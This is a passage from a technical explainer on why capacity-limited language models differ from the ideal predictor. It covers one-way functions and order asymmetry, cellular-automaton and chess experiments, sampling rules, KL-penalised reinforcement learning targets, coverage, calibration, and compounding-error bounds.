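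For the prediction optimum, the order of the hash and its text makes no difference to the total loss. The entropy of a pair is the same whichever part comes first:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

Finzi and colleagues prove that this symmetry fails for predictors with limited computation. Their Theorem 13 concerns a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of n bits, so that every output comes from exactly one input. Let X be a random string of n bits and let Y = f(X). Then, assuming such functions exist, for every constant c and all large enough n,

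H_poly(Y) + H_poly(X|Y) > H_poly(X) + H_poly(Y|X) + c log n,

where H_poly is the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers.

The proof bounds each term separately. X and Y are each uniformly random on their own, so the loss from predicting either one alone is n bits, to within a constant. The loss from predicting Y given X is at most a constant, because a fast program can compute f. To bound the loss from predicting X given Y, suppose we draw one guess from the best fast model for each Y. If the guesses are right with probability s, the model's average loss is at least −log s, because the average of a negative logarithm is never below the negative logarithm of the average. Drawing these guesses is a fast method of inverting f. Since f is one-way, s must fall below 1/n^c once n is large enough, so the loss is at least c log n.

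This argument guarantees only a modest gap, because the definition of a one-way function still allows a fast model to invert f with very small probability. If we also knew that no fast model could invert f more often than one time in 2^200, the same argument would guarantee a gap of at least about 200 bits.

As a corollary, if a fast model can predict such pairs in both orders and does so well with the input first, then for large n it assigns at least one pair very different probabilities depending on the order, which violates Bayes' theorem. The optimum can't do this, since its predictions in both orders come from one distribution. A limited model may therefore have no single consistent estimate of how common a pair is, even if its predictions in the easy direction are nearly perfect.

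Finzi and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in trained transformers, using 8 steps of rule 30, the cellular automaton that looks random after many steps. Mathematicians believe rule 30 is hard to run backwards, though nobody has proved it. A transformer can easily run a few steps of rule 30 forwards, unlike SHA-256, and Finzi and colleagues wrote a program for a single step in a language that describes what transformers can compute. The trained models reached the lowest possible loss when running rule 30 forwards, but in reverse their loss stayed above the minimum at every row size tested.

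The next experiment used real data, a large collection of online chess games. One version listed the moves before the final position, and the other listed them after it. Playing through the moves gives the final position, but predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game got there. Models with 1 to 160 million parameters had a higher loss when the position came first. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, perhaps because the models had learned only surface patterns that don't depend on the order.

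The models trained in the harder order also learned more structure, as measured by epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the other models and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A model with a higher loss therefore hasn't necessarily learned less, because the loss also depends on how much the order of the text leaves the model to work out.

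### Working out what the writer already knew

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that is about to name the murderer. A model can predict the name well only if it has worked out the solution from the clues. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit, and so never had to deduce the answer.

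The experiment with hidden cells, described earlier, has the same form. The program that produced the rows had every starting cell, while the models had to infer the missing ones, apparently by trying every possibility. At most five cells were missing, so there were at most 32 possible starting rows, but with forty missing there would be about a trillion. A model that couldn't try them all would need another method or would have to treat part of the output as random.

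Finzi and colleagues also tested a problem with an efficient solution. They used Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had eight symbols and its own random table of probabilities. They gave a transformer the table with the entries for some symbols missing, then had it predict a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the complete table.

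The model predicts best by looking up the current symbol's entries when they are visible and estimating them from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence when they are missing. The transformers first learned to use the visible entries, and relied on overall symbol frequencies when entries were missing. Later in training, they also learned to estimate the missing entries. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both, and they learned more structure than models that saw the whole table or none of it.

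The program that generated the sequences only looked up probabilities in a table, but the transformers learned to estimate that table from examples. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text can require more than writing it. It doesn't show an effect of limited capacity, though, because an optimal predictor would also have to estimate the table. Finzi and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best fast predictor's program can be than the program that generated its data.

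### Many patterns instead of one rule

Rule 54 gives a clearer example of a method that a model learns because its computation is limited. The rule fits in one line, and a predictor with enough time could apply it repeatedly. A predictor that can't run every step can still forecast a later row fairly well by recognising the moving patterns in the first row and working out where they will end up.

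The experiment described earlier compared predicting a later row directly with working through the rows in between, over 64 steps. Finzi and colleagues call the models that produced intermediate rows looped models. These models split the calculation into 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. The comparison counted both the length of the model's description and its remaining errors, including any on the intermediate rows.

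Looping helped only above a certain computing budget, where the amount of learned structure dropped. Below that budget, the structure in the direct models grew with the budget, which may have been because they were learning more kinds of moving patterns and more of their collisions. Only the split into 16 stages helped, probably because each stage covered just 4 steps and the model could apply the short rule. With 2, 4 or 8 stages, each stage was probably still too long to simplify much.

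Finzi and colleagues inferred these methods from the losses, without examining the inside of the models. The drop in structure marks the budget at which one kind of model overtakes another, rather than the point at which a single model learned the rule during training. The better model's training data also included the intermediate rows. A model trained only on first and last rows might keep learning patterns for as long as that lowered its loss.

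Even so, the experiment shows why the best solution for a limited predictor can differ in kind from the optimum. If the interpretation of the losses is right, the direct models contained a list of patterns that are not stated in the rule, rather than a rough copy of the rule with a few mistakes. The list is longer and less accurate than the rule, but much quicker to use.

Chess has a similar contrast. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but this would take an impossible amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays extremely well using a network with tens of millions of learned parameters. It was trained to win games rather than to predict text, so the example shows only that the contrast also occurs outside cellular automata.

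A limited predictor can also learn the typical results of a process without learning how the process produces them. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace out a shape like a butterfly's wings. The system is chaotic, and over the period they chose, a tiny error in the starting point would grow by a factor of about ten trillion. The model's loss was nearly the same whether or not it saw the starting point, so the model had apparently not learned to use that information. Yet the points it generated reproduced the butterfly shape quite accurately. It had apparently fallen back on the overall distribution of points, much as a predictor might guess a stranger's birthday by drawing from the overall distribution of birthdays.

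### How far this applies to language

The most direct evidence from ordinary text is earlier work, cited by Finzi and colleagues, in which models predicted English better from left to right than from right to left. An optimal predictor would have the same total loss in both directions, so the difference must come from the limits of the models or their training. The comparison shows that the asymmetry in Theorem 13 has a counterpart in natural language, but not what the models learn in place of the optimum.

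The toy systems also establish only what is possible, not how common it is. Each has a known generator that fits in a few lines of code. Human text comes from millions of people reacting to a complicated world, and nobody has a short program that would reproduce it, even with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues mention a direct simulation of physics as a candidate, but it would need far more computation than any physical observer could have. With natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, without the sudden drop they saw with rule 54.

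A model may also be able to copy much of the process behind a text with little computation. In a worked solution to a school algebra problem, each line follows from the one before by a step that a model can carry out, so predicting the solution and solving the problem involve much the same work. The same applies to the systematic mistakes Kulveit describes, since a model can predict a common slip in subtraction by making the same slip. A finished essay shows much less of how it was written. Its author may have written the conclusion first, thrown away two drafts and checked the figures in a source that the essay doesn't mention. The model sees only the final wording and has to predict it from left to right, using whatever regularities it can find.

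A language model could therefore follow the writer's reasoning in some passages and rely on unrelated patterns in others, and the text would look the same. Its average loss would not reveal the difference either, because a large enough set of patterns can predict familiar cases as well as the real process does. The difference would appear in unfamiliar cases. A model that had learned rule 54 itself could handle any arrangement of cells, while one that relied on a catalogue of patterns would fail when two patterns met in a way it had not learned. These unfamiliar cases matter most for arguments that infer a model's behaviour from that of the optimum.

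## How do sampling rules and reinforcement learning change the approximation?

Developers usually train a base model further, often by rewarding good responses, and then apply sampling rules that favour likely tokens, so most people never see text drawn directly from the base model's probabilities. Both steps mostly reweight text that the base model could already produce. They remove much of the probability from bad text and some from rare but good text.

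### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values favour the more likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches p, then discards the rest.

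Suppose a model assigns probability to five sensible words after "The soup was too" and to 30,000 bad tokens that each have a probability of one in a million.

| Next token | Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 60.9% | 29.1% | 54.3% | 52.1% |
| salty | 30% | 29.3% | 19.6% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| cold | 12% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
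| thin | 4% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 0 | 4.2% |
| garlicky | 1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |
| All bad tokens | 3% | 0.01% | 36.0% | 0 | 0 |

If every position were like this one, a passage of 100 tokens sampled without any rule would have a 95% chance of containing a bad token. A temperature of 0.7 cuts that chance to about 1%, but it also cuts the probability of "garlicky" by three quarters. Top-p removes "garlicky" entirely, and top-k with k = 3 also removes "thin". Both rules therefore undo the mass-covering behaviour that training produced.

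No single setting suits every context. With k = 40, the model would keep all five sensible words, but also 35 bad tokens with a negligible total probability. After a word like "The", thousands of continuations are reasonable, and k = 40 would discard nearly all of them. Top-p adapts to such contexts but can be too strict when one token dominates. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a document starts with "Donald" and GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other surname. They propose removing a token only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the model's uncertainty rises.

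In the column for T = 1.3, each bad token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their total share rises from 3% to 36%. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) measured how temperature affects the accuracy of thirteen models. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on difficult multiple-choice questions, while the others lost at most 10. The six models more often ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers.

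Truncation rules such as top-k and top-p recovered almost all of this loss. But at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, they did not improve accuracy for the models that stayed accurate as the temperature rose. Deployed systems mostly use default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so truncation may matter little for the accuracy of such models in normal use. La Rosa used 50 questions per test, so a gain of up to 9 points remains possible.

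### The target of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The grader may be a program that checks answers to maths problems or a model that predicts human preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that maximising reward alone makes the model's distribution collapse. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is either the base model or a version already trained on example responses.

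Write q₀(y) for the starting model's probability of a whole response y, q(y) for the new model's, and R(y) for the reward. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

J(q) = E_q[R(y)] − β E_q[log (q(y) / q₀(y))].

The second average is the reverse KL divergence between the new model and the starting one. To find the best q, define

G(y) = q₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log(G(y)/q₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels q₀ and leaves

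J(q) = β log Z − β E_q[log (q(y) / G(y))].

The first term does not depend on q. The average in the second term is the reverse divergence from G, which is zero when q equals G and positive otherwise. The target of training is therefore G, which is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(R/β) and renormalised. In the Bayesian reading, the starting model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence.

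Suppose two answers are equally likely initially and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The target makes the better answer exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, the odds are 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common setting, they exceed 10^43 to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the target never gives zero probability to a response that the starting model could produce. The worse answer's probability does stay above zero here, but it is below 10^-43, so the answer will never appear in practice.

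If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same for every β. Suppose a model gives 30% to one correct answer, 2% to another and 68% to wrong answers. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a small β moves almost all the probability to the correct answers, which end up with about 94% and 6%. The rarer correct answer becomes about three times as likely as before, but the more common one is still 15 times as likely as the rarer one.

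This target only approximately describes what some popular algorithms optimise. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √s, where s is the chance of a correct answer, instead of s itself. With a KL penalty on whole responses, the best solution would still multiply the probability of every correct answer, relative to wrong ones, by the same factor, but that factor would no longer be exp(1/β).

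### Does the direction of the penalty decide diversity?

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, takes the standard view that reverse KL reduces diversity because it is mode-seeking. Some researchers have therefore replaced the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty to try to preserve more kinds of response.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this reasoning. The direction of a divergence matters when a restricted model fits a fixed target, but here the penalty helps to define the target itself. With a forward penalty, the target becomes

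G(y) = β q₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. For the two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the two formulas give the better answer these probabilities:

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
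| 0.001 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |

Both targets concentrate as β falls, which supports their main point that the strength of the penalty and the differences in reward matter more than the penalty's direction. Direction still has some effect. At β = 0.001, the forward target gives the slightly worse answer a probability of one in 200, so a user could still find it by sampling repeatedly. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also reports that a forward penalty clearly outperformed a reverse one, though it measured divergence from a filtered version of the current model instead of from the starting model.

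GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random choice of 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The target formula alone does not explain a complete collapse, because with equal rewards it preserves the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Chance probably contributed, because an answer that happens to appear more often during training also receives more reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

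They raise the rewards of good but unlikely responses until the target gives all good responses the same probability. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for matching a known distribution, measuring the match by counting the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning therefore need not reduce diversity if developers choose a target that preserves it.

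### Coverage

The target may give more weight to a rare answer, but training can reinforce that answer only if the model generates it. In 500 attempts, a model has a 99% chance of generating a correct answer at least once if the answer's probability is 1% per attempt, but almost no chance if it is one in a billion. Coverage describes whether a model gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them.

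In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure failures of coverage by

Cov_N = the share of real responses y for which p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N,

where p is the true distribution and q is the model. A lower value is better. They relate it to best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and a grader picks the best. If the training data contain good answers often enough, the failure rate of best-of-N is roughly proportional to Cov_N.

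Cross-entropy can miss this because it averages log(p/q) over all responses, whereas coverage counts only the responses with a very large ratio. For example, one model might give every real response half its true probability and put the rest of its probability on nonsense. A second model might be almost exactly right on 98% of responses but give the remaining 2% only a quadrillionth of their true probability. Both have a forward divergence of about 0.7 nats. The second is better if a user samples once, but no realistic number of samples will produce responses from the remaining 2%. The first needs only about twice as many samples as a perfect model if a grader can reject the nonsense.

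A low divergence guarantees some coverage, since Cov_N is at most the divergence divided by log(N/e). But this divergence is measured over whole responses, so it usually grows with their length. At Chinchilla's estimated excess loss of 0.16 nats per token, a thousand-token response has a divergence of 160 nats, and the bound is uninformative until N reaches about 10^70.

Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can achieve much better coverage than this bound suggests. On every training example that a model fails to cover, its logarithmic penalty is at least log N higher than the true distribution's, so a model that misses many examples cannot fit the data best. Missing a few rare responses barely reduces coverage, even when it greatly increases the divergence. If a response has a true probability of 0.1% and never appears in 500 training examples, a model that copies the observed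 frequencies gives it zero probability. This omission makes the divergence infinite but lowers coverage by only 0.1 percentage points.

They also trained models on a graph reasoning task. The divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was a better predictor than the divergence of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed.

Their main theorem assumes that the model class can represent the true distribution, which a capacity-limited model cannot. Without that assumption, coverage may worsen as the divergence between the data and the best model in the class grows. Coverage is also hard to measure on natural text because nobody knows the true probabilities.

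### Measured losses of diversity and calibration

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the diversity of responses from several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. A version that reasons before answering kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and one that answers directly kept 34%. Versions trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

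Most of the loss therefore came from other stages. The reasoning version lost 62% when it learned to imitate responses from just two other models. That stage used cross-entropy, which cannot add variety that the data lack. The direct version lost 38% through imitation and another 23% through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so these results are not a direct test of the penalised target.

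Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On primary-school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning version. But with 16 attempts, every model found a correct answer to 94–97% of the problems. Further training had mainly made the models more reliable at producing correct answers that the base model could already produce. In other tasks, it also reduced variety among correct responses. On tests of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses.

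Further training also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while models with further training were often overconfident. In one family of models, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example responses but became much worse after DPO.

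Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident even if its original probabilities were right. Suppose it gives 70% to A and 30% to B, and each is correct that often. It earns the most reward by always answering A, which means giving A a probability of 100% when A is correct only 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. At T = 0.5, the model would give A 84%.

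Miscalibration can also come from sources other than reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning, because their most common answer was usually right but appeared in too few samples to reflect that accuracy. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models assign more confidence to an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

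### What reweighting can repair

A deployed model is roughly a reweighted version of a limited predictor. This description isn't exact, because further training changes parameters that all responses share, but it helps explain which of the predictor's gaps developers can close by reweighting.

Reweighting works well when good text already has enough probability and a rule or grader can separate it from bad text. It can remove the small probabilities spread across bad tokens, and it can make a model reliable at maths problems it previously solved only sometimes. It can also make a model write out useful intermediate steps more often, which gives it more computation for the final answer. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning version of Olmo from writing out its steps, its accuracy on the maths problems fell by 18%.

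Reinforcement learning cannot supply information that neither the model nor the grader has. If a model has not stored someone's birthday, a few thousand samples will almost certainly include the right date, but only a grader with the correct birthday can identify it. Rewards can instead train the model to answer "I don't know". If the task is to give the hash of an unseen file, the model would never generate the right answer, so even a perfect grader would not help.

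Limited capacity can also prevent a model from reaching the reweighted target. The model that could not remember the first word produced mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles" half the time. If a grader rewards only the real names and β is small, the target is half "New York" and half "Los Angeles". The model still cannot represent that target, so it earns the most reward by producing the same city every time. It then produces no mismatched pairs, but it also never produces the other city, which makes up half of the real text. A forward penalty would keep a little probability on the other city's words, but they would appear almost entirely in mismatched pairs.

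## What is guaranteed about a model close to the optimum?

A small excess loss limits how far the probabilities of a model's next few tokens can be from those of real text, but at the excess losses estimated for Chinchilla this limit is useless beyond about a dozen tokens. Researchers have proved more useful guarantees for when no simple change to the model would lower its loss. Under certain conditions, such a model's short continuations pass every small statistical test and its confidence matches its accuracy, even when its loss is far above the optimum.

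### From loss per token to whole passages

The probability of a passage is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The forward divergence of a passage is therefore also a sum, which mathematicians call the chain rule:

divergence over k tokens = sum over the k positions of E_p[divergence of the next token].

The divergence over k tokens is a sum of k terms, one for each token. Each term is an average over real text, so all the earlier tokens are correct. If the excess loss is d nats per token, the divergence over k tokens is kd on average.

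Pinsker's inequality turns this divergence into a limit on probabilities. For any yes-or-no property of the k tokens, such as whether they contain a false date,

|probability under the model − probability in real text| ≤ √(kd/2).

Cao and Vempala prove this for continuations that start at every position of a real document, averaged over positions. The table shows the limit for the two main estimates of Chinchilla's excess loss and for a much better hypothetical model.

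| Tokens (k) | d = 0.25 nats | d = 0.16 nats | d = 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1 (no information) | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 100 | No information | No information | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | No information | No information | 0.71 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at an excess loss of 0.25 nats per token, the limit is uninformative for sequences of eight or more tokens. Keeping the limit below 0.1 for a thousand tokens would require an excess loss below 0.00002 nats per token. Reaching that loss would take about 10^22 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, according to the corrected Chinchilla fit.

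A model can be good even when the limit is uninformative, because the divergence counts every difference from real text, whether or not it matters. Suppose half of all documents use British spelling and half American, and one token in ten depends on the choice. A model that ignores the earlier spellings and picks at random each time has an excess loss of about 0.07 nats per token. Over a thousand tokens it has almost no chance of spelling consistently, so a reader can nearly always tell its documents from real ones. Its facts could still be correct and its arguments sound.

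The average error per token can also understate the error on long sentences. If every token had the same expected error, a sentence's error would be that average times its length. LeBrun and colleagues compared this estimate with the errors of two GPT-2 models on their artificial language. The actual errors exceeded the estimate by more as sentences got longer. Longer sentences are usually rarer, so their tokens were probably harder to predict.

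### The compounding-error dispute

The chain rule describes a model reading real text. When the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any wrong ones. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this makes such models "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, then

probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n.

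If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem, and he repeated the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and permanent when a checker guides the model.

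If a model can recover from errors, the share of tokens at which it is on track need not fall to zero. Suppose it goes wrong with a probability of 1% per token but, once wrong, has a 10% chance per token of getting back on track. That share then settles at 91%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) rules out recovery by measuring errors with a distance that later tokens cannot reduce. This measure suits a task in which every token must match a reference, but not a proof whose author notices a mistake and corrects it.

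Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a qualitative sketch of this, with no values fitted to data, in which the error rate grows by a factor of 1 + c at each step. If the rate starts at 1% and c is 0.01, it reaches 2.7% by the hundredth step.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant error rate. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and propose that nearly all the risk lies in these key tokens. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 each have a 1% chance of error and the rest have none, the text is correct 40% of the time. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, a text of 10,000 tokens is correct only 0.01% of the time, so the decay is still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that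 the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They have not measured that growth, and they describe their framework as a synthesis rather than a derivation.

A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text can drift away from the training distribution without becoming incoherent or false, as the spelling example illustrates. The prediction optimum also generates one token at a time, without any errors building up, so generating text this way is not the source of the problem. Whether errors grow with length must therefore depend on how a model falls short of the optimum.

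### When errors grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues make this dependence precise using the squared Hellinger distance between the model and the data. This is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all documents, where p and q are the probabilities of a document under the data and the model. It is 0 when the model matches the data and 2 when the two have no documents in common. For any scoring of documents between 0 and 1, the model's average score is lower than real text's by at most the square root of this sum.

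Suppose the true distribution is one of M candidate models, and training picks the candidate with the lowest loss on n documents. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n.

The document length H does not appear in the guarantee because longer documents give a wrong candidate model more chances to make errors but also provide more evidence against it. A candidate whose errors build up over a document gives real documents too little probability, so the true model assigns the training data a higher probability than the candidate does.

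The formula gives no useful number for a real language model. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, log M is about 8 × 10^11. If Chinchilla's training text consisted of 1,000-token documents, n would be 1.4 billion and the limit would be about 1,100, but the distance can never exceed 2. The result still matters because it shows that growth with length is not inevitable.

The guarantee fails when no candidate is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a choice between two models. In a version of their example, each document is a prompt followed by H words. These words are all "no" after a rare prompt, which starts 0.1% of documents, and all "yes" after any other prompt. Some of these other prompts are tricky, and they start 0.23% × H of all documents.

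Model A is perfect except after the rare prompt, where it gives each "no" a probability of only 10%. Model B is perfect except after tricky prompts, where it gives the first "yes" a probability of 80% and is right from then on. Model A's penalty is 2.3 nats for every word of a rare document, while Model B's is 0.22 nats for a whole tricky document.

| Length H | Excess loss per document, A | Excess loss per document, B | Wrong documents, A | Wrong documents, B |
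|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 nats | 0.005 nats | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.23 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 400 | 0.92 nats | 0.21 nats | 0.1% | 18.4% |

With enough data, next-token training selects model B at every length, because its loss is less than a quarter of model A's. Yet B generates 46 times as many wrong documents as A at a length of 100, and 184 times as many at 400. Cross-entropy penalises A's rare failure again at every word, although a document can only be wrong once. More data would not help, because B's true loss is lower.

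The share of tricky prompts rises with H in this example, so the example shows what is possible but not what happens in ordinary text. The factor also depends on how badly a model can underestimate the probability of a real token. If the true probability is never more than W times the model's, the factor is at most roughly proportional to H log W. With no such limit, it can be arbitrarily large. However, Rohatgi and colleagues cite a proof that errors need not grow with length if some candidate is close to the truth in chi-squared divergence, which penalizes severe underestimates even more than forward KL divergence does.

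### What a better training method could gain

One can avoid the growth by comparing candidates on whole documents and limiting how much any document counts. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, takes the ratio r of the probabilities that two candidates give to a document and scores it as

(√(1/r) − 1) / (√(1/r) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. It then chooses the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. At a length of 100, each rare document counts about 1 against model A, instead of 230 nats. Each tricky document counts only 0.056 against model B, but there are 230 times as many of them, so the method picks model A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that its error is at most a constant factor worse than that of the best candidate, whatever the length. But it has to search over pairs of models, which makes it impractical for large networks.

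Changing the loss on individual tokens cannot achieve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that fits each position separately, there are cases where its squared distance is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the document length H, even with unlimited data. The proof applies to models with separate parameters for each position, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. In the proof's examples, the best candidate's squared distance is also only 2^−H, or about 10^−30 for documents of 100 tokens, so even a hundredfold increase would be undetectable.

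A simplified language model combines fixed features linearly and turns the result into probabilities. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for this model can reduce the factor to one that grows more slowly than every power of H, though a factor such as √H remains possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens, one algorithm learns the text in blocks of K tokens and reduces the factor to about H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but the time rises steeply as K grows. A developer could therefore reduce errors by using more computation, at least in this simplified setting.

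### Passing every small test

Cao and Vempala require only that no small test can distinguish a model from the true distribution, which is weaker than requiring the two to match. A test takes the beginning of a real text and a k-token continuation, real or generated by the model, and either flags the continuation or does not. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags real ones. If a test for unclosed brackets flags 6% of the model's continuations and 1% of real ones, its advantage is 0.05.

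Anyone who has such a test can use it to improve the model. Let α be the advantage. Multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^−α, then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. For a window of k tokens, the loss on real text falls by

−log Z − α × (share of real continuations flagged).

The first term is at least (α − α²/2) times the share of the model's continuations flagged. The difference between the two shares is α, so the total fall is at least α² − α²/2 = α²/2. Windows must not overlap, so only about one position in k can start a window, and the fall per token is roughly α²/2k. Cao and Vempala prove a fall of at least α²/4k. In the example with brackets and a window of 20 tokens, this bound is 0.00003 nats per token.

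The improved model still produces one token at a time. To compute how much to lower each token's probability, it must compute how likely the test is to flag what comes next. Cao and Vempala build a network that does this by running through every possible continuation of k tokens. This network is only slightly larger than the original because it needs a second copy of only the original's working memory.

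The guarantee holds even if nobody knows the test. Suppose training has found the lowest-loss model of a certain size, and some small test has an advantage above ε against it. The construction then gives a slightly larger model whose loss is lower by more than ε²/4k. So if the best slightly larger model does not improve the loss by that much, no small test has an advantage above ε against the original model.

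A suitable size must exist because the loss cannot keep falling. A model that gives all V tokens in the vocabulary equal probability has a loss of log V, and no loss is below zero. The loss can therefore fall by ε²/4k at most 4k log V/ε² times. Cao and Vempala choose a starting size at random from a range containing ten times that many sizes. With probability at least 90%, the next size up lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, so training two models is enough.

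For a small fixed vocabulary, their theorem guarantees a model with these properties:

- No test with at most ℓ nodes and τ steps of computation has an advantage above ε.
- The model's size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, however long the documents are.
- Its running time is at most τ(k2^k)^(O(k/ε²)), which is exponential in the length of the window.

The constants are far too large to be practical. For tests with 1,000 nodes, windows of 20 tokens, an advantage of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the smallest network in the procedure has about 130 trillion nodes. The number of steps it is allowed per token has more than eight million digits. Cao and Vempala expect exponential time to be unavoidable for some data, such as factoring prompts. They assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on the true distribution and leave open how much data this would take.

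The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed amount of working memory. It does not cover transformers, which can look back at all earlier tokens. Cao and Vempala present the result as an answer to accumulated error, but it covers only the first k tokens that the model generates after a beginning taken from real text.

Within its window, however, the guarantee can hold even when Pinsker's inequality is uninformative. For example, a fast model might treat a pseudorandom generator's bits as coin tosses. Once the earlier bits determine the seed, the model has an excess loss of 0.69 nats on each further bit. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative from the third such bit on, but no fast test can distinguish the model's output from the generator's.

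### Calibration without the optimum

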